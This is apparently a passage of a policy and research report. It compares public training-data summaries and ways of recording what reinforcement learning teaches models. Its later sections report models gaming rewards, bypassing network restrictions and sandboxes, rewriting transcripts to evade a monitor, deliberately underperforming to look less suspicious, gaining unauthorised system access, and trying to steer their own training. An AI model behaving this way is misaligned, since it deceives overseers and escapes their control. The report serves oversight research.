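Even if a provider reported its rollouts as synthetic data, readers would learn little. On the form, the provider mainly names the model that generated the data, which in this case would be the model being trained. The size estimate would also exclude rollouts, because it covers the data as it stood before training and can leave out datasets that change.

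For copyright purposes, leaving out rollouts is mostly reasonable, because a model's attempt at an arithmetic problem usually has no outside author who could object. That reasoning doesn't apply to the tasks, since someone may own the textbook problem or code repository that a developer turned into an exercise.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release. In the general section, OpenAI lists synthetic data as part of a mixture of more than 10 trillion tokens of text but does not give its share. It says the disclosures also apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so the same document could cover a version with much more reinforcement learning. However, EU rules require an update if new training data changes what the summary should contain.

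According to the section on synthetic data, OpenAI generated text, images, video and audio with models including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also used unnamed specialised models, some its own and some from other companies. These models may have produced examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, safety and other purposes, especially where training data was scarce.

If GPT-5.6 wrote solutions for GPT-6 Astra to learn from, the new model could have learned, by distillation, methods that GPT-5.6 had discovered through its own reinforcement learning. Providers are supposed to use the form to link to the summaries of the models that generated the data, but OpenAI gives no links. It also doesn't specify which GPT-5.6 model it means. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin lists a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but could not find one for GPT-5.6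 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra.

Under "other sources", OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks. It gives the example of experienced professionals working on "data representing real-world knowledge work". This could mean that the professionals wrote sample answers for fine-tuning, in which case the model would have learned from documents that show how to do the work. It could also mean that they wrote tasks and marking schemes for reinforcement learning, in which case the model would have had to find its own way of doing the work.

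OpenAI doesn't mention reinforcement learning in the summary. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company lists reinforcement learning, pretraining and alignment among the areas of research and investment behind the model. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports improving how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. The company may still have filled in the form correctly, because it has no field for whether a provider used the method.

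### Anthropic and Apertus

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text and image in the training data. Preference data records which of several responses a person or model preferred. The summary does not state how many prompts there were, where they came from or whether programs checked any of the answers.

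Anthropic describes its synthetic data less specifically than OpenAI does. It names only types of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, and adds that some of the data came from its own unreleased models. Its entry for other sources covers only physical texts that it acquired.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5, an open model, gives a total of 17 trillion tokens and names and links to each large dataset. But the section on synthetic data has only a tick for "yes". Readers who want more detail would have to look at the institute's published code for preparing the data. As of July 2026, the institute had not yet released the post-training part of that code for version 1.5.

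| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from two platforms | All named and linked |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Three named, others described | Types only | No information |
| Reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Prompts and preference data | Not mentioned |
| Rollouts or verifiers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

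Apertus is by far the most open of the three about documents, and the least informative about text that models wrote.

### How the AI Accountability Lab scored the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade these documents. An evaluator answers up to 242 questions about the completed form, giving 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient one. A second person checks the answers. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, and questions that don't apply drop out. With s for the mark on a question and w for its weight, the score is

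100 × Σ(w · s) / Σw

For example, ticking the box about crawlers has a weight of 3, and listing the most relevant domains has a weight of 25. On those two questions alone, a provider that ticks the box but gives no list would score 3/28, or about 11%.

The AI Accountability Lab gives each summary two scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether people can find and understand it. According to the lab's *Methodology*, evaluators assume that an entry is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, so a high score doesn't confirm that the provider told the truth.

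The AI Accountability Lab had scored 64 summaries when it published its *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+, and Apertus 1.5's got a B+ and an A+. Ten summaries got at least a B+ on both, and none of those came from the largest AI companies. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none.

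A single gap can change a grade a lot. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave that summary only a C and a C+ because the institute had ticked "yes" for crawlers without adding details. The transparency score for that section was 2%, compared with 80% in the later overview.

### How well they serve copyright holders

The large companies' summaries are of limited help to someone who wants to know whether a company used their work. The AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. OpenAI and Anthropic list only types of site, such as technical repositories and document-sharing services. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's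 summary to show whether Reddit was a source.

Common Crawl is a series of web collections made at different times, and the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers don't say which ones they used. A website owner who finds one of their pages in a collection therefore can't tell whether a provider that names Common Crawl trained on that page.

The summaries are more useful for preventing future use. OpenAI and Anthropic name their crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and describe how the crawlers respond to a website's instructions not to crawl it, so the site's owner knows which ones to block. Some other companies, including Mistral, had not named theirs by August. An owner can also search Apertus's large datasets by following the links to them.

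### What the scores leave out

The AI Accountability Lab scores synthetic data and other sources together in one section. In that section, GPT-6 Astra scored 89% for transparency and 70% for usefulness, compared with 51% and 41% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's summary could score high without mentioning reinforcement learning because none of the section's 28 questions is about rollouts, training tasks or verifiers. Questions about which models generated the data carry 57% of the weight.

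Claude Opus 5's usefulness score of 41% is consistent with a calculation based on only three questions. The first, with a weight of 17, is whether the description of other sources is readable. The other two, with a weight of 12 each, are whether the provider links to the summaries of the models that generated its data and whether it describes what those models were trained on. Anthropic's summary passes only the first, which would give 17/41, or 41.5%.

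The score for Apertus is harder to explain. Its section on synthetic data has only a tick, but the AI Accountability Lab gave it 100% for transparency and treated usefulness as not applicable. One of the lab's own questions is whether a provider that ticked "yes" also identified the models.

The summaries are an even weaker guide to abilities. OpenAI reports on its launch page that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The model's training summary lists source code and coding examples among the training data, but mentions nothing about finding or exploiting flaws.

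Anthropic's summaries for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5 got the same scores in every part about training data, though the documents themselves may differ. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its security skills, which a reader could not have inferred from the scores.

### California's broader wording

California has had a similar law since January 2026. *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 that they make available to Californians. Developers must state whether they used synthetic data generation, but explaining why is optional.

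California's *Civil Code section 3110* defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This fits a program that invents patient records similar to real ones, but it fits a rollout poorly, because a solution to a mathematics problem doesn't statistically resemble the question. The pretraining text could arguably count as the seed data, since the model learned its patterns from that text, although reinforcement learning deliberately changes those patterns. Even if the definition covers rollouts, a developer would only have to disclose that it used synthetic data generation.

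Under the law, developers must also describe how their datasets further the system's intended purpose, which the EU form doesn't require. A collection of reinforcement learning tasks is a dataset too, so a developer might have to explain that it used software repair tasks to improve the model's programming. The law counts testing as part of training, so the description would also cover data used to evaluate a model. But the summary only has to be high-level, so a developer could probably meet the requirement with a sentence or two.

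### Lists of documents as filters

Developers can also use an inventory to decide what to leave out before training. For Apertus, the Swiss National AI Institute checked which sites were blocking common AI crawlers in January 2025, then removed those sites' pages from earlier crawls as far back as 2013. A list of documents works well for this because website owners object to the use of particular pages, and removing those pages meets the objection regardless of what the model learns from other pages.

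Filtering is a less certain way to prevent an ability. The best evidence that it can work is still *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

That was a demanding test of whether a model can relearn a subject from documents, but not of what it can learn from tasks and scores. Researchers could test the latter by giving a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same reinforcement learning, then testing both on the missing subject with many attempts per question. The experiment would be affordable because the *Deep Ignorance* models are about the size of the model Yue and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning.

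The result would probably depend on what the filter had removed. A model that can't work out a fact learns it very slowly from scores, so practice on unrelated problems should not bring back the details of a virus. A procedure is easier to recover if its steps remain in the training text, as they did for Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model. If a filter removed every document showing a complete laboratory procedure but kept the documents on each technique, the model might still be able to combine the techniques. Removing the documents on techniques as well should work better, since the controlled experiments found little sign that models can acquire missing skills through practice, but it would also remove much more ordinary science.

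The filter also has to cover reinforcement learning material, including the answer keys to any multiple-choice questions on the removed subject. An agent that can search the web during training could find the documents the developer removed.

Outsiders can't check any of this from a public summary. The European Commission's form has a section on removing illegal content, but most scientific writing about pathogens is legal. OpenAI says it filtered GPT-6 Astra's data for safety but doesn't name the subjects it removed.

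## Keeping records of environments, rewards and tested abilities

A developer has far more information about a training run than it publishes. Even when no document describes a skill, the developer can keep a list of the environments and their verifiers, the rollouts, copies of the model saved during training, and test results for the finished model. Some of these records cost much more than others, and only some can reveal a skill that nobody has thought to look for.

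### Lists of environments

A list of environments is the closest equivalent to a list of documents. Keeping one takes little extra work, because the developer needs the same information to run the training. *RLVE* (2025) includes a public example, a suite of 400 environments, each with a verifier. The smallest training collection has only multiplication. The next adds division, sorting and a game called EuclidGame, and the largest has 256 environments, including one on shortest paths. The researchers kept 50 of the 400 out of training for testing, because no one can tell from a list of practice tasks whether the practice helps with anything else.

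A fuller list would describe each environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) sorts more than 200 influential environments by seven properties, which its researchers labelled by hand in order to study trends. A developer could use the same properties as a form. For the rewriting task that Abdulsalam and colleagues gave their small model, the entries might be:

| Property | Entry |
|---|---|
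| Number of agents | One |
| What the model can observe | The whole problem |
| Kinds of input | Text |
| Possible actions | Writing tokens |
| Reward | 1 for the right format and final symbol, otherwise 0 |
| Domain | An artificial language |
| Abilities required | Applying the rewriting rules |

All of this is accurate, but it leaves out the shortcuts the model learned. The last entry comes closest, but whoever fills it in can list only the abilities they expect the task to need. The form has no obvious place for the 256-token limit, which made the shortcuts necessary. If the form had included that limit, a careful reader might have guessed that the model would learn to compress its steps.

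### When the reward differs from its description

A list of rewards gives what the developer intended to reward, but the training program may reward something else. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company trained Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 with a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model kept gaming it by adding too many disclaimers. An entry that read "reward for honesty" would have misled readers.

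Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company checked the environments for Mythos Preview before training. It looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score without doing the task properly, and for instructions that didn't match the reward. It found and fixed numerous problems. But Anthropic has not measured what share of problems this review catches, and later behaviour in training showed that the review had missed some. A separate review looked for environments in which a model would score better by gaining power or by pursuing goals far beyond its task, but gave no environment a high rating for this.

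By the spring, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged, and flaws appeared faster than they were fixed. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, introduced a specification that every environment and reward had to meet, and required each repaired environment to pass a new check. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults that included reward hacking and broken tasks. A list made before the freeze would have included these environments without showing their faults. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

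A record of such flaws may give more warning than task names. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its isolated test computer, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model didn't go as far before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Because the experiment used so many flawed environments, it can't show how much harm a few would do in an ordinary training mixture.

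### Reading the rollouts

Rollouts show what the model did to earn its rewards, including the first time it used a new method, but people can read only a tiny part of them. Each training step for Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6 model produced roughly 3.3 billion tokens of rollouts. At that rate, about 1,400 steps would produce 4.6 trillion tokens, as many as the OLMoTrace index contains. That much text would be cheap to store, since it would take up about 18 terabytes at four bytes per token.

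For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training and used another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to help summarise them. The system rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers reviewed the results. They found that Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The system also flagged Mythos Preview in about 0.2% of episodes for extending its access after being blocked, for example by recovering information deliberately hidden for the task.

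A sample of this size works well for established behaviour. Among 300,000 transcripts, a rate of 0.01% means about 30 examples. But a kind of rollout that occurs once in a million has about a 74% chance of being absent from the sample. The first successes with a new method could easily be that rare, and GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. By the time a sample includes the method, training may already have made it common.

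The summaries could also miss a skill that looks ordinary. Cheating is likely to stand out as concerning, but getting slightly better at finding bugs in every task probably won't, even if those small gains add up to the ability to attack a browser.

To find out how much its monitoring missed, Anthropic ran it on examples of known reward hacks. It detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe issues if they appeared in training. It failed to detect some of these reliably:

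- doing only the part of a task that the grader would check;
- stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it;
- trying to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor put down to inefficiency;
- a hack that the prompt had described as permissible.

Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of detected hacks to make them harder to spot. With one attempt, it lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but no hack fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below it. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train models against the monitor. A more basic limit is that the 90% figure covers only hacks that someone had already thought of.

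A correct warning can still be hard to interpret. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first let employees use it. Monitoring had found reward hacking that loosely resembled the problems seen later, but nobody could tell how it would affect the model's behaviour in real work. The most concerning behaviour appeared during early internal use, in complex settings that neither the training environments nor the tests reproduced.

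OpenAI has published comparable examples from the reinforcement learning of an internal model. The model sometimes reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it asked for its output to be left out of training. In others it considered what training might reinforce and carried on anyway, and someone reading only a log of its actions could not have told these cases from ordinary work.

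### Reasoning that the log leaves out

Logs of this kind are useful only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, studied two abilities that make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without it and controlling what it reveals. Base models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control over the text. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

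Pretraining is now improving quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. On a logarithmic scale, perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence linking perplexity to unwritten reasoning and asks all leading laboratories to publish their perplexity figures. Even a developer that keeps every rollout could therefore have a less complete record of each new model's reasoning than of the previous model's.

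For now, models probably still leave evidence of how they did a long task in their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do much longer mathematical tasks with written reasoning than without it. Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its accuracy on mathematics, so the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording. In another test, models had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

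Mistakes in training can also make the written reasoning less trustworthy. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning. A model could then learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the finished model. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for taking so long to notice it. OpenAI disclosed a similar accident and tests of whether it had done damage. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer writes that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about the affected models.

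An archive of rollouts would therefore be more useful if it also recorded which information the reward code had access to. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish standard indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on, including that the monitor catches harm. The conditions form a chain, so if several indicators look bad, the earliest of them in the chain suggests where monitoring first failed.

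### Saved copies of the model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. Checkpoints are useful mainly because researchers can run new tests on them later. If someone discovers an unexpected skill in the finished model, they can test earlier checkpoints to find out when it appeared. They could also test a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning to see whether the base model already showed the skill occasionally.

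A developer can afford to store copies of a model saved throughout training. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero takes about 1.3 terabytes, so saving one every 400 steps of its 10,400-step run would take about 35 terabytes. Testing the copies thoroughly would cost more. Giving each of the 26 copies 1,024 attempts at 100 problems would require about 2.7 million attempts, half as many as the model made during the whole training run. A developer would probably settle for a few attempts per problem, and so miss skills that the model still showed only rarely.

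Checkpoints also let a developer undo what a model has learned, once someone notices a problem. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The habit had spread from environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared and changed the environments. Two checkpoints can narrow the search for a cause to the few days of training between them, but those days may include millions of rollouts. Finding the rollouts responsible would require the attribution methods that have so far proved unreliable.

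### Whether testing makes source lists unnecessary

Some people would test the finished model instead of recording how it was trained. A test works the same way whether a skill came from a document, another model's output or trial and error. For example, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 was not specifically trained for computer security tasks, so a list of its environments might not have revealed its skill at them. Yet five tests, along with external testing by the UK AI Security Institute, showed that it was better at security than Opus 4.8 and worse than Mythos 5. They also showed that it had improved at finding flaws but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

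Measures of training can miss much of what tests detect. OpenAI has proposed comparing developers' progress by the perplexity of their base models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that this leaves out everything after pretraining, and notes that Anthropic has stated a preference for capability tests. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite almost three years of progress between them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open models whose base models had equal perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores.

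Testing for an ability requires somebody to think of the test. Anthropic audits each model's behaviour in 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios that people mostly wrote by hand. Another model runs the sessions and can improvise, which widens the search. But Anthropic's auditing methods failed to detect the problem in a model it had deliberately trained to sabotage code. The model inserted bugs only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions, and the audit had not produced that situation. The company describes finding the most concerning behaviours before release as "challenging".

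A low score is also hard to interpret, because a weak prompt or too few attempts can hide an ability. R1-Zero's template, for example, hid most of one small Qwen model's ability in mathematics. For most of its tests of covert abilities, Anthropic did not fine-tune Mythos Preview to bring out its best performance. In one of these tests, the model had to take a harmless action at a specified low rate, and it did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Transcripts suggested that this was because the model tended to doubt its method and start again whenever the method called for the action. In a separate test of AI research, it deliberately submitted a weaker result to look less suspicious, and the scores alone would not have revealed either cause.

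Testing for dangerous skills is itself risky. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. The company paused external security tests of unreleased models while it added precautions.

Developers can use training records to decide what to test. During training, Mythos Preview used a technique to get around network restrictions, and an auditing model later elicited the same technique by asking Mythos Preview to find a way past them. Someone who had read those rollouts would have known to run that test. Testers can also use lists of training environments to identify skills close to the ones the model practised. These lists are less useful for skills that grow out of general improvement, as Opus 5's apparently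 did. To find those skills, a developer has to test widely, with enough attempts to catch an ability that is still unreliable.
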